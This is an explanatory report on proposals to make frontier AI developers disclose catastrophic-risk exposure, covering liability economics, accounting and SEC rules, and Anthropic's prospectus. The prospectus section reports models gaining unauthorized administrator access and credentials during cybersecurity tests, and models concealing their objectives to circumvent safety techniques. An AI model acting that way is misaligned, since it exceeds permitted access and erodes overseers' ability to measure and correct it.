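# Mandatory Disclosure of AI Companies' Catastrophic-Risk Exposure

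## What disclosing catastrophic-risk exposure would mean

An AI company's catastrophic-risk exposure is the total losses its systems could cause other people in a catastrophe, including losses that no court could make the company pay. These catastrophes range from a cyberattack on infrastructure, or a pandemic that someone starts with an AI system's help, to human extinction. Proposals for mandatory disclosure would require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to report this exposure in some form. Some versions add an outside audit of the report and payments into a common fund.

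Two bodies of law resemble a duty to disclose catastrophic-risk exposure. Company and securities law makes firms report their finances to investors, and newer AI laws, including ones passed in California and New York, make developers publish information about safety. In July 2026, members of the US House introduced a bill that would bring in audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). A duty to report exposure would borrow from both bodies of law, because it concerns financial losses that would fall mostly on other people.

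### Soares's argument and the accountant's comment

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California non-profit, made one version of the case on the forum LessWrong in 2023. He started from the principle that whoever damages others should pay for it. A factory owner who has to pay for the harm caused by his lead dust, for example, has a good reason to find another metal or contain the dust. The principle fails when the damage exceeds what the person responsible owns, because society then absorbs the rest.

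Liability insurance is the usual remedy when people could cause more damage than they can pay for. Suppose a hundred equally wealthy people each have a 1% chance of causing damage worth ten times their wealth. On average, one of them will cause it, and the group can cover the loss if each person contributes a tenth of their wealth. Soares called it "theft with extra steps" to take such risks without the money or insurance to cover the damage.

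Insurance also does not work for extinction. Insurers would sell cover against it for very little because they would never have to pay a claim. Soares concluded that an AI company would have to pay in advance, directly to the people whose lives it puts at risk. He did not think the world had the means to arrange this, and instead advocated a state-enforced global halt to AI development.

A former certified public accountant who had moved into AI safety research commented on the So8res post that insurance was the wrong frame. The commenter argued that AI companies should show the possible cost of a catastrophe in their accounts, that external auditors should review the figure periodically, and that the proceeds should go into a pool for averting the disaster. Ordinary citizens could then see from the published accounts that one of the four big audit firms had checked them. The commenter did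 not settle who would manage the money.

The accounting treatment of uncertain losses is a more natural analogy than pension accounting, which the comment offers as the nearest one, because a pension is a debt to identifiable people and a possible catastrophe is not. The comment also misnames the international standards it cites (those on employee benefits, retirement plans and intangible assets are IAS 19, 26 and 38, not IFRS). A provision (US rules call it an accrual) is an amount that a company enters in its accounts now for a cost whose timing or size is uncertain. A contingent liability is a possible obligation that depends on an uncertain event, and the company describes it in the notes to the accounts without entering a debt.

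Another reader of the post estimated that the industry would have to pay about $100 billion a year. The estimate used a forecast of a 0.38% chance of an AI apocalypse before 2100, valued the world at twenty years of its economic output, and spread the bill over 77 years. The same reader called the scheme underspecified. Soares agreed, and replied that he was not proposing any particular policy. He claimed only that risking other people's lives and property without the means to pay is an indirect form of theft, and that where everyone would die, payment has to come beforehand. The accounting proposal is therefore the commenter's, and it could fail even if Soares is right. A different reader objected to charging for harm that has not happened, arguing that whoever sets the charge gains wide discretion and could use it against activities that a free society should permit.

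### Externalities and the judgment-proof problem

Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. The economist A. C. Pigou described such costs in 1920 and proposed a tax equal to the harm. ZNetwork's *Is Climate Change an Externality?* recounts Ronald Coase's 1960 reply that governments have no obvious way of knowing the right level of pollution, and that a smokestack harms health only if people live near it. Coase's doubt about knowledge applies fully to AI, because any charge on developers requires an estimate of the harm. His point about neighbours applies much less, because nobody can move away from a pandemic and eight billion people cannot bargain with a handful of firms.

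A company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages a court could order against it, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it less. *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes an example from Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who has joined OpenAI to build a policy team, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. In the example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, releases a model that an attacker uses to do $5 trillion of damage. Ball put the company's worth at $800 billion, so a judgment for the full sum would make it insolvent and leave most of the damages unpaid. He concluded that such a company has little incentive to guard against the event if doing so costs real money today.

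Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) put Anthropic's valuation at $965 billion in June, and by October CNA's *Anthropic’s record US$2 trillion stock market listing highlights growing risks* (2026) reported an expected listing at up to $2 trillion. Even at $2 trillion, Ball's hypothetical damage is two and a half times the company's value.

Baker thinks "little incentive" is too vague, and calculates how much incentive the company has to avoid a disaster. Let *p* be the probability of the disaster, *D* the damage and *C* the most that the company can lose. Society's expected loss is *p* × *D*, but the company's is only *p* × *C* when *D* is larger than *C*. Baker sets *C* at $400 billion, half the company's market value, because much of that value is goodwill that would vanish before it could be used to pay damages. If the probability is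 1 in 10,000 and the damage is $5 trillion, society should be willing to spend up to $500 million to avoid the disaster, and the company only $40 million.

Those sums assume that the money would remove the risk entirely. Baker also tries a model with diminishing returns, and its figures imply that each additional $20 million or so cuts the probability of disaster tenfold. A company that counted only its own losses would stop at $13.3 million, leaving society with an expected loss of about $109 million (Baker's figure of $122 million seems to include the money spent). A company that counted everyone's losses would spend $35.2 million. On these assumptions, a twelvefold difference in the losses counted produces less than a threefold difference in spending. The inputs are illustrative, but the example shows that the harm from a judgment-proof developer depends on both the size of the disaster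 and how well safety spending works.

Lawfare cites two disasters that give a sense of when the cap would matter. Hurricane Katrina did an estimated $125 billion in damage, and the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. A company worth $965 billion might conceivably survive a bill for the hurricane, though it couldn't readily turn all of that value into cash, but it could not pay for the pandemic. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), calls the most extreme harms "practically non-compensable". He includes extinction and any disruption that stops the courts from working, but also an accident that kills a million people, because the award would bankrupt the company and exceed any plausible insurance policy. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) argues that nobody could hold insurers to account for such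 losses either.

Competition may also keep a company from slowing down once it has calculated its own exposure. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a working paper in which Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn model a race to build AI with human-level abilities across many tasks. In their model, each firm divides its resources between speed and safety, and the more firms there are, the more each puts into speed. Firms may keep racing even when the expected value of success is negative, because a catastrophe would hit them whether they took part or not. But they also found that if one firm can credibly commit to moving more cautiously, its rivals should slow down too. An audited report might make such a commitment credible.

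### Four demands, not one

The accountant's comment combines four demands that lawmakers can accept or refuse separately: that a company describe the risk, quantify it, have the report audited, and pay into a fund.

A written description is the least demanding form of disclosure. By CNA's count, about 94 of the 335 main pages in Anthropic's prospectus already cover risks of all kinds. But descriptions are hard to compare between companies, and a company can write at length without committing itself to anything.

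Disclosing a number would allow comparison, but it also draws the sharpest objections. Hindustan Times' *You can’t trade your way through the AI apocalypse* relies on the economists' distinction between risk, where the probabilities are quantifiable, and the vaguer threats from AI, where the evidence is thin and neither buyers nor sellers of insurance know what it should cost. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* calls for critics and believers alike to examine the actual pathways to disaster and the assumptions behind seemingly precise figures. That is a strong argument against a single headline probability, but a weaker one against a published scenario with a range of losses and stated assumptions, which would give critics the material they want to examine.

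Auditors can check a description as well as a number. They state how confident they are in a report, which the profession calls assurance, and "reasonable" assurance is stronger than "limited" assurance. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* contrasts an Illinois law, under which auditors assess whether a developer follows its own safety framework, with a federal bill that would also require them to judge whether the developer's measures are adequate. A company could pass the Illinois test with a poor framework. Another concern is who pays the auditor. Scholl recalls in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that, before the 2008 crash, a bank that could not get the top credit rating from one agency took its loans to a more compliant one.

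Payment doesn't require the other three, since a government could charge every frontier developer a flat fee and publish nothing. The fee would raise money but leave Baker's gap in incentives unchanged, because a careful company would owe as much as a reckless one. To change behaviour, the charge has to vary with the risk, which requires an estimate of that risk. A fund that compensates victims is of no use after extinction, which is why the accountant wanted the money spent on prevention. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* likewise recommends using developers' fees to support safety research.

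### Who reads which document

Investors, regulators and the public need different information, and companies already address them in different documents. The accounts record what a company owns, owes and earns, and an independent auditor gives an opinion on them. A catastrophe would appear there only as a cost to the company. Securities filings, such as the prospectus a firm issues before selling shares to the public, add risk factors, which describe what could harm the business. The test for what investors must be told is materiality, meaning whether a reasonable investor would consider a fact important. Safety reports, the newest of the three documents, cover a developer's tests and safeguards, and their main readers are regulators and the public.

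Documents for investors cannot disclose the whole exposure because of the judgment-proof problem. In Baker's example, the shareholders have lost everything once damages reach $400 billion. As owners of that company, they lose no more in a $5 trillion disaster than in a $500 billion one. A filing could therefore fully meet the materiality test and still leave out $4.6 trillion of the $5 trillion in harm. Shareholders with broad portfolios would bear some of that harm through their other holdings, but a company's filing describes threats to its own business.

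Regulators may want to know whether a company could pay for an accident, and they can receive in confidence details of a weakness that would help an attacker if the company published them. Members of the public carry most of the loss, and most have no contract with the company. They can vote and complain, but they need a disclosure short enough to read. People not yet born can't vote or complain, and in a speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026), a minister named costs to later generations as one reason institutions are likely to spend too little on preventing extinction.

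### When a precedent carries over

Lawmakers have already made companies report environmental clean-up costs, climate risks, mine safety violations and, in the case of banks, plans for their own failure. Some industries also pay into disaster funds. Whether any of these is a good model for AI depends on five conditions: an obligation that already exists, a record of past losses, facts that an outsider can check, a reader who can act on them, and a payer who can pay. How much each condition matters varies among the four demands. For example, a company can describe its risks in writing without a record of past losses, but a fund needs solvent payers.

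A company that is legally required to clean up polluted land already has a liability, so a disclosure rule only has to make the company report it. Most of an AI company's catastrophic exposure is not yet a liability, because usually no one has a claim until harm occurs, and much of the loss could not be recovered afterwards. A disclosure law for AI would therefore have to create a new category of reportable fact or tie the report to a new duty to pay.

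Actuaries use past losses to price future ones. Motor insurers have data on millions of accidents, but insurers of AI lack reliable incident data and fear that losses could be exceedingly large, according to EconoFact. Hindustan Times reports that a body that writes standard policies for the American insurance industry released a template in 2026 that excludes damage from generative AI across a wide range of claims. Smaller incidents may in time help insurers estimate smaller losses, but they will be little help in estimating the largest ones, because a single event would be the only data point.

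If a frontier developer cooperates, outsiders can check facts such as whether it ran the tests it describes, who can access its model weights, and how many incidents it logged. They cannot observe the probability of a catastrophe, so an audit could confirm that the company followed its stated method for estimating that probability without showing that the estimate is even roughly correct.

Readers must also be able to act on the report. Khomyn argues in *Anthropic's record US$2 trillion stock market listing highlights the growing risks* that disclosure works when investors can price a risk and choose to avoid it, and that they can do neither with AI. According to an estimate in CNA's version of the commentary, about 44% of an S&P 500 index fund now depends on how well AI does, so ordinary savers cannot easily avoid the risk. Regulators are better placed to act if they have legal powers and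 a standard to apply. In June 2026, Ball complained in *What Should Be Done*, published on his own site, that the US government was holding back new models without knowing what safety standards would satisfy it. A fuller report from the developers would not by itself have supplied that standard.

One large developer might be able to cover a loss on the scale of a hurricane, and several together might cover more. A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make frontier companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage beyond what the responsible firm can afford, modeled on the associations that step in when an American insurer fails. The limit on compensation would then be the companies' combined resources, but the disaster would probably reduce those too, since investors who had just watched one AI company cause a catastrophe would likely mark down the others.

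## Deciding whether the exposure counts as a liability under accounting rules

Under both US and international accounting rules, a company records a liability only after the event that creates it has happened. This condition keeps nearly all of a frontier developer's catastrophic-risk exposure out of its accounts, however likely or well measured the danger is. Lawsuits, promises to customers and defects in products already sold can be recorded.

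### The US test

ASC 450-20, part of the US accounting rules written by the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), covers loss contingencies. These are existing situations that may prove to have cost the company money, depending on future events. *Contingencies, commitments and guarantees* (2025), a handbook from the audit firm KPMG, gives the example of customers injured by a structural failure on a company's premises. The injuries have happened, but nobody yet knows how much the customers will claim or win.

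A company must accrue a loss, charging it against profit, if it is probable that the company had incurred the liability by the date of the accounts and the amount can be reasonably estimated. Under the standard, "probable" means likely, "remote" means that the chance is slight, and "reasonably possible" covers everything in between. This wording, excerpted in PCAOB's *AU Section 337B* (1975), dates from 1975 and gives no percentages. KPMG believes that accountants in practice use "remote" for a likelihood of 10% or less.

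If a loss is only reasonably possible, or is probable but impossible to estimate, the company records nothing and describes the matter in the notes to its accounts. There it must give the possible loss or a range, or state that it cannot estimate the loss. The company does not have to disclose a loss if the chance of it is remote.

The estimate can be rough. In one of FASB's examples, a company expects to lose a case and puts the damages between $3 million and $9 million, with no figure in that range a better estimate than any other. It accrues $3 million and discloses that it could lose up to $6 million more. KPMG stresses that the accrued amount is what the company expects to settle for, not an expected value. This matters for rare disasters, because a company with a 5% chance of owing $5 trillion has an expected loss of $250 billion but would report nothing on KPMG's reading of "remote".

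When a company knows about an injury before the victim has made a claim, it must judge whether a claim is probable. If it decides that a claim is not probable, it neither accrues nor discloses anything. If it decides that one is, it assesses its chance of losing in the usual way. The 1975 text notes that a catastrophe "predictably engenders claims for redress", so a company could hardly disclose nothing after a large one.

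Companies have reason to write as little as possible in these notes, because admitting that they expect to lose a lawsuit encourages their opponent and raises the price of settling (Above the Law, *Inside Straight*, 2011). Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, have some sympathy, and companies may group similar cases. But according to KPMG, the staff do not accept that a company can omit a range of possible losses because it lacks "precision" or "confidence", since the standard requires neither. They also challenge companies that report a large loss without having mentioned the possibility in earlier filings (Deloitte, *Contingencies, Loss Recoveries, and Guarantees*).

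### The international test

IAS 37, the international standard on provisions, requires a company to record a provision when it has a present obligation as a result of a past event, will probably have to pay, and can estimate the amount reliably. The obligation may be legal, or it may be "constructive", meaning that the company's conduct has led others to expect it to pay.

According to KPMG, "probable" means more likely than not under the international rules, which is a lower threshold than the American one. A loss with a 60% chance of occurring might therefore be recorded as a provision under the international rules but only disclosed in a note under the American rules. Where every figure in a range is equally likely, IAS 37 uses the midpoint, so the company facing damages of $3 million to $9 million would record $6 million, instead of $3 million under the American rules.

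Obligations that do not meet these conditions are contingent liabilities, and the company describes them in the notes unless the chance of paying is remote. In extremely rare cases, it may withhold details that would seriously prejudice its position in a dispute, but it must still disclose the general nature of the dispute and explain why it withheld the rest.

### Why a future catastrophe fails both

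Under FASB's concept of a liability, a company has no present obligation until the triggering event occurs, even if that event is virtually certain. FASB gives the example of a company with an uninsured fleet of vehicles. The company may have a good idea of what next year's accidents will cost, but it must not accrue for them now, because those losses belong to the year in which the accidents happen. IAS 37 leads to the same result.

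Better forecasting would therefore not bring an AI catastrophe into the accounts. Even if a developer's own staff put the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic at 60% and could estimate the damage to the dollar, the developer would still record no liability. Whether anyone can estimate the probability of such an event matters a great deal for other forms of disclosure, but accountants rule out a liability before they consider its probability.

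The rules on defective products come closest to an exception. A company that discovers a hazard in a drug or toy it has already sold may have to accrue for injuries before anybody sues. In KPMG's view, the accrual should include the cost of future incidents if the company sold the defective products by the date of the accounts. A developer that released a model for anyone to download, then found a dangerous flaw and could not recall the copies, might have to do the same analysis. But it would accrue only if claims were probable, and a disaster with a chance of a few percent would probably count as remote.

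Lack of insurance does not create a liability either. In KPMG's example, a farming business with no insurance against wind damage cannot record a loss for future crops, even if storms have hit it repeatedly. Unlike an insurer, a company that insures itself has no policyholders to whom it owes money. ASC 450-20 also does not require a company to disclose that it is uninsured. This gap matters more as insurers withdraw from AI. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for commercial liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. A business whose insurer adopts one of these exclusions may take on a new risk without any change to its balance sheet.

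Anthropic's prospectus warns of "potentially significant uninsured losses" (quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*). The warning is a risk factor, and the accounts record no amount for it.

### Why companies cannot build up reserves

Before 1975, a US company without insurance could accrue for its own future losses, as Jorgensen and Mano recount in *FASB Statement No. 5*. Some property insurers had also begun to charge part of the cost of future disasters against each year's income. According to the SEC's *Accounting Series Release No. 134* (1973), they argued that their premiums included money for losses that occur irregularly, and that matching income with costs required a reserve. The argument has some merit, because without a reserve, an insurer that collects hurricane premiums through nine quiet years and pays out in the tenth will look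 more profitable in the quiet years than it is.

Managers can use a reserve for future catastrophes to smooth profits, by adding to it in good years and releasing it in bad ones. FASB's 1975 standard ended accruals for self-insurance, and ASC 450-20 bars any accrual for general business risks. FASB reasoned that profits fluctuate when a company keeps a risk, and that the accounts should show those fluctuations when they occur. Three decades after the 1975 standard, PropertyCasualty360's *Bifurcation No Panacea for Finite Deals* (2006) still listed smoother earnings among the uses of finite reinsurance, a type of contract that may pass very little risk to the reinsurer. A reserve for AI catastrophes would be even easier to abuse, because there would be no history of claims to show that a figure was inflated.

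Jorgensen and Mano, writing after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and a DC-10 crash in Chicago, objected that FASB had rejected disclosure as well as accrual. Two companies can publish similar accounts even if one has insured against a disaster and the other would be ruined by it. KPMG defends the rule on practical grounds, arguing that insurance practices vary so much that it would be hard to identify which missing policies a company should report. That is a fair point about companies in general, but it has less force for a small group of developers and a defined class of catastrophes.

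Some countries outside the United States allow or require catastrophe reserves. Japan requires insurers to hold them for most classes of general insurance, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Unlike Many Countries, U.S. Doesn't Allow Cat Reserves for Future Events* (2011). Fuji Fire and Marine had a reserve of about $482 million for damage to homes when the 2011 earthquake struck. Its majority owner, the American insurer AIG, noted that US rules prohibit reserves for future catastrophes. *Catastrophe Risk*, a study by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that insurers in all six European countries it covered could build up tax-deductible reserves as of 2004.

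It is less clear whether these reserves make an industry safer. Tax Notes' *CRS Analyzes Catastrophic Risk Insurance Reserves Deduction* reports that supporters told Congress the reserves would help insurers survive a major disaster. GAO doubted that they would add much capacity, since insurers might build them up in place of other protection, and expected them to reduce tax revenue. All of these reserves belong to insurers, which receive premiums for bearing risk, while an AI company receives none from the strangers who bear the risks it creates.

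### Pensions and promises to customers

The former accountant's comment on the So8res post used pension accounting under IAS 19 as its model. Pensions do show that companies can record payments due decades later. But an employer owes a pension because the employee has already done the work, so nobody doubts that the debt exists. Actuaries estimate its size using mortality tables based on very large numbers of past deaths. When they misjudge how long pensioners will live, the company records the corrections as the "actuarial gains or losses" that the comment mentions.

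An AI catastrophe has no equivalent of either the completed work or the tables. Another commenter on the post raised the statistical part of this objection, arguing that there is no dataset from which to calculate a frequency, and that a probability understood as a degree of belief would not be objective.

The accountant would also require a company to record the charge unless it could guarantee that its AI would not destroy the world. This reverses the normal burden, under which a company must leave a loss out of its accounts until an event has created an obligation. Under existing rules, a company that included the charge would be misstating its accounts, although the comment accuses AI companies of misrepresenting their finances by omitting it.

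Recording the liability would not raise money for a common fund, although the comment also assumes it would generate "proceeds." ASC 450-20 explicitly warns that an accrual, which is a bookkeeping entry, sets aside no money and gives no financial protection. Pension funds hold money because employers pay into them, often under separate funding laws, and an AI fund would likewise need its own payment rules.

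Guarantees are a better analogy than pensions, because a company can owe something under a guarantee before any loss occurs. ASC 460 covers guarantees and indemnities, including promises to cover a customer's loss if a specified event occurs, such as an adverse court judgment. Signing the promise is the past event that a liability requires. For guarantees fully within the standard, the company records one liability for standing ready to pay and another for the payments it may have to make. For others, it only has to disclose the guarantee in a note. The standard excludes a company's guarantee of its own future performance, so the treatment of an AI indemnity depends on its terms.

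Anthropic's prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). ASC 460 normally requires a company to disclose the maximum possible payment under a guarantee, or to state that the guarantee has no limit. Readers then know that the exposure is unlimited, but not how much the company might realistically have to pay. Because the indemnities protect customers, the victims of a pandemic would benefit only indirectly, if they won damages from a customer whose indemnity covered the claim.

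### Four items on one developer's books

The table shows how the rules apply to four items that a frontier developer might face, excluding any too small to matter to investors.

| Item | Has the event happened? | US rules | IAS 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement | Yes | Liability for any amount still unpaid | Same |
| Pending lawsuit over past harm | Yes, if the allegations are true | Accrue if a loss is probable and estimable; note if reasonably possible | Provision if a loss is more likely than not and estimable; otherwise a note unless remote |
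| Intrusion by an AI agent, with no claim yet | Yes | Nothing unless a claim is probable; then as for a lawsuit | As for a lawsuit, allowing for the chance that nobody claims |
| Possible future pandemic | No | No accrual or required note | No provision or required note |

The copyright settlement is the easiest to classify. Anthropic had copied the books, authors had sued, and the two sides agreed on an amount. Even before an agreement, an offer to settle usually sets a minimum for the probable loss, according to PwC's *US GAAP*, and Deloitte considers that presumption extremely difficult to overcome. Once the settlement is binding, it is an ordinary debt. The company normally records the full amount and accounts separately for what it can recover from insurers. Sellers reports that insurance did not cover the whole settlement, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds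 to cover multi-billion dollar AI* reported that Anthropic was using its own resources to help fund it.

A pending lawsuit requires more judgment. The company's lawyers weigh the merits of the case and the experience of other defendants, which is limited when the claim concerns a new kind of AI system. At first, the company will likely disclose in a note that a loss is reasonably possible but that it cannot estimate the amount. The lack of an estimate gets harder to defend as the case proceeds. KPMG says that being unable to estimate a probable loss rarely keeps a company from accruing it, and cites a 2020 SEC order against a company that had not accounted for certain asbestos claims. A developer could also set money aside for lawsuits. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had only about $300 million of insurance cover for emerging AI risks and was considering self-insurance from its roughly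 $60 billion of investor funds. Setting cash aside this way would make OpenAI better able to pay claims, but would not create an expense or a liability.

The intrusion is the most awkward of the four cases. For accounting purposes, the obligation dates from the incident rather than the lawsuit, so the past-event condition may be met. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* mentions several real intrusions by AI agents and reports Anthropic's warning that the law on such claims is unsettled. If the owner of the breached system has shown no awareness of a possible claim, US rules require the developer to disclose the matter in a note only when a claim is probable and the developer has a reasonable chance of losing. The developer may be the only party that knows what its agent did, and what investors learn depends on its own guess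 about whether the victim will sue. A government enforcement case would make private claims more likely, and the developer would have to revisit its judgment.

The possible pandemic does not affect the accounts until it starts. If it started after the financial year ended but before the company published its accounts, the company would still not accrue the loss for that year, though it might have to add a note so that the accounts were not misleading. A developer could therefore go from no recorded liability to insolvency within a single reporting period.

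### What a standard-setter would have to change

FASB would have to drop its requirement that a liability arise from a past event before companies could record one for a future pandemic, and the international board would have to do the same with IAS 37. Lowering the probability threshold would not be enough. If the change applied to all companies, vehicle-fleet owners would have to record losses from next year's crashes, and airlines would have to do the same for future crashes. FASB could limit the change to frontier AI developers, but their managers would then be including a speculative figure in reported profit, which the 1975 standard was meant to prevent. The recorded liability would also exclude losses for which victims have no legal claim.

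Lawmakers could put a smaller amount on the balance sheet without changing the accounting standards. KPMG counts activities that create a statutory liability among the events that trigger an obligation. For example, paying wages makes an employer liable for employment tax. If a law charged developers a fee for each frontier model they trained, the fee would become a liability when they trained one. However, the accounts would show only the fee, not the size of the possible disaster.

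Requiring companies to disclose the exposure in a note would take a much smaller change to the rules. ASC 450-20 exempts uninsured risks and general business risks from disclosure. Topic 275 does require companies to disclose certain business risks, but its rule on uncertain estimates concerns conditions that already exist and changes expected within about a year. FASB could require a note on severe losses even where the chance is remote or the event has yet to happen. Companies can also disclose voluntarily now, because FASB says it does not discourage disclosure of uninsured risks "in appropriate circumstances". Companies usually fear that disclosure will help an opponent in court. That fear is weaker when there is no opponent, although victims of a later disaster might cite the note as evidence that the company had known of the danger.

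A separate statement would suit the full exposure better than a balance-sheet entry or a note. It could give a range of losses to other people under stated scenarios without treating them as money the company already owes. A law could also require it from developers that publish no accounts. But the audit of the accounts would not automatically cover the statement, so the law would have to provide for checking it. A note could then cover only what concerns investors most directly: how much of a large loss the company has insured, and which of its indemnities have no cap.

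## Checking what AI companies tell investors about catastrophic risk

A company may have to warn investors about a possible AI catastrophe even if it owes nothing for it and records nothing in its accounts. The duty comes from Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules for the written parts of company filings. These rules cover a company's prospectus and, once it has listed, its annual report (Form 10-K).

### Three duties and a test of importance

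Item 105 of Regulation S-K requires a company to discuss the material factors that make its shares speculative or risky. The company must give each risk a heading and explain concisely how it affects the business. Risks that could apply to any company go at the end under a "general" heading, and a section of more than 15 pages needs a short summary. Item 105 does not require a probability, an estimate of the loss or an account of the company's precautions.

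Item 103 covers legal proceedings, including those that a company knows a government authority is considering. It exempts ordinary routine litigation and damages claims worth no more than 10% of the company's current assets. The exemption for damages claims is large for a rich developer. Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, so Item 103 would let it leave out a damages claim of $13 billion, almost nine times its copyright settlement. The accounting rules might still require a note in its financial statements.

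Under Item 303, managers must discuss known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on revenue, profit or cash. The SEC treats "reasonably likely" as a threshold between "remote" and "more likely than not". A developer might have to explain that its insurance is getting more expensive, or that a pause in training will delay a product. It probably would not have to discuss a pandemic that its managers reasonably thought had a 1% chance of happening.

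All three duties depend on materiality. The leading case on uncertain events is *Basic v. Levinson*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1988. Basic had publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks, when it was. Shareholders who had sold their stock before the merger was announced sued the company. Basic argued that merger talks were immaterial until the two sides had agreed on a price and structure. The Court rejected this argument and held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on its probability balanced against its expected magnitude for the company as a whole. A merger is so important to a small company that talks can matter to investors even when they may well fail.

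This test has no minimum probability. Suppose a developer worth $1.5 trillion has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster that makes its shares worthless. Shareholders' expected loss is $15 billion a year. Many investors would want to know about that, but none of it would appear in the accounts. The Court described a balance, not a formula, so a judge would not have to accept this calculation. But the company could not dismiss the risk as immaterial just because the disaster was unlikely.

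In *Basic*, however, the Court also said that silence is not misleading unless some other rule requires disclosure. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), it added that investors suing over an omission under one of the main anti-fraud provisions must point to a statement that the omission made misleading, even if Item 303 required the missing information. People who buy shares in an initial public offering (IPO) have a stronger claim, because the Securities Act of 1933 makes a company liable for leaving required facts out of its registration statement. A developer therefore has the most reason to write a long list of warnings when it first goes public.

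### Anthropic's warning

Anthropic's prospectus appeared on EDGAR, the SEC's public database of filings, on 26 October 2026. Risk factors take up 28% of the document, based on the page counts in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the risk factors run to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO prospectus.

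In the best-known sentence, Anthropic writes that advanced AI systems could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if companies develop and operate them without enough safeguards and oversight. The danger is greatest if people misuse or weaponize the systems, or if the systems replicate or operate with a high degree of autonomy. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company acknowledges this concern exists even "within our organization".

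The blogger thezvi found this too mild, complaining in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that existential risk appears "briefly only in the passive voice" and that Anthropic treats most problems of controlling its models as prosaic. The complaint has some force, because a concern that people hold about AI in general is mainly a threat to a company's reputation, and an investor could read the sentence without learning how likely Anthropic thinks its own models are to do the damage.

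Other passages are more informative because they describe Anthropic's own systems. Four of its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, according to Mills, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

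Anthropic also discloses that its evidence about safety may be getting weaker. Its models have become better at circumventing some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and the company's ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline as a result". The models write a large and growing share of Anthropic's code and do some of its safety research, so a model that misbehaved inside the company could damage the work meant to detect its misbehavior. CBS News quotes a related warning that flaws could pass from one model to the next and be "difficult to detect or remediate". Investors can learn from these disclosures that the company is less sure of its tests than a list of passed tests would suggest, though they cannot use them to calculate a probability.

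Anthropic had a legal reason to describe real incidents as well as possible ones. In 2021, a federal appeals court allowed investors to pursue a claim that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had misled them by reporting no material change in its risk factors after discovering a security flaw in its Google+ social network. A developer would risk a similar lawsuit if it warned only that its agents "could" break into other people's computers when they already had.

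The passage on insurance gives the most information about the size of a possible loss. Anthropic warns that no single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. It adds that it may be unable to buy insurance for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. This implies a possible loss larger than insurers could or would cover, but an investor would need to know the industry's capacity for AI risks to put that in dollars.

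Anthropic also warns that a serious incident at any frontier developer, not just Anthropic, could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to a passage quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A shareholder who spread money across several AI companies would still be exposed to this risk.

### The missing numbers

Anthropic gives exact figures when a contract specifies them. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* cites at least $110 billion owed to Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, and up to $120.5 billion for computing power from SpaceX's AI business.

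The warnings about catastrophe appear to contain no comparable figures. Mills, CBS News and Boston 25 News quote the risk factors at length, and none reports a probability of catastrophe or an estimate of the loss. Reporters would almost certainly have reported a percentage chance of human extinction in a share prospectus, so its absence from their coverage is fairly good evidence that the prospectus doesn't give one. The coverage is weaker evidence about insurance limits, which are easier to overlook, but National Law Review's commentary on the insurance passage doesn't mention a limit either.

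The situation is similar for safety spending. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, Anthropic called its safety work "resource-intensive" in a draft of the prospectus that Reuters reviewed in September, but gave no figure. Separately, the company said that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety during a sample week in July. That figure is a start, but it covers one week and leaves out salaries. In the prospectus, Anthropic also commits $200 million to working with governments on the economic effects of AI, which is separate from preventing catastrophes.

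Some people at Anthropic have published probabilities elsewhere. Nolan recalls that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, put the chance of AI killing humanity within the next decade at more than 10%. These unaudited personal estimates still matter legally, because courts judge a missing fact against the "total mix" of information available to investors. Anthropic could argue that investors could easily find Amodei's figure even though the prospectus left it out.

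Companies also have a legal reason to leave such numbers out. Congress created a safe harbour in 1995 that protects many company forecasts from private lawsuits, but the protection does not cover forecasts made in connection with an IPO. An estimate of catastrophic losses would therefore have less protection in an IPO prospectus than in an annual report a year later. Because Item 105 does not require an estimate, a cautious lawyer would advise against volunteering one.

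### Other listed developers

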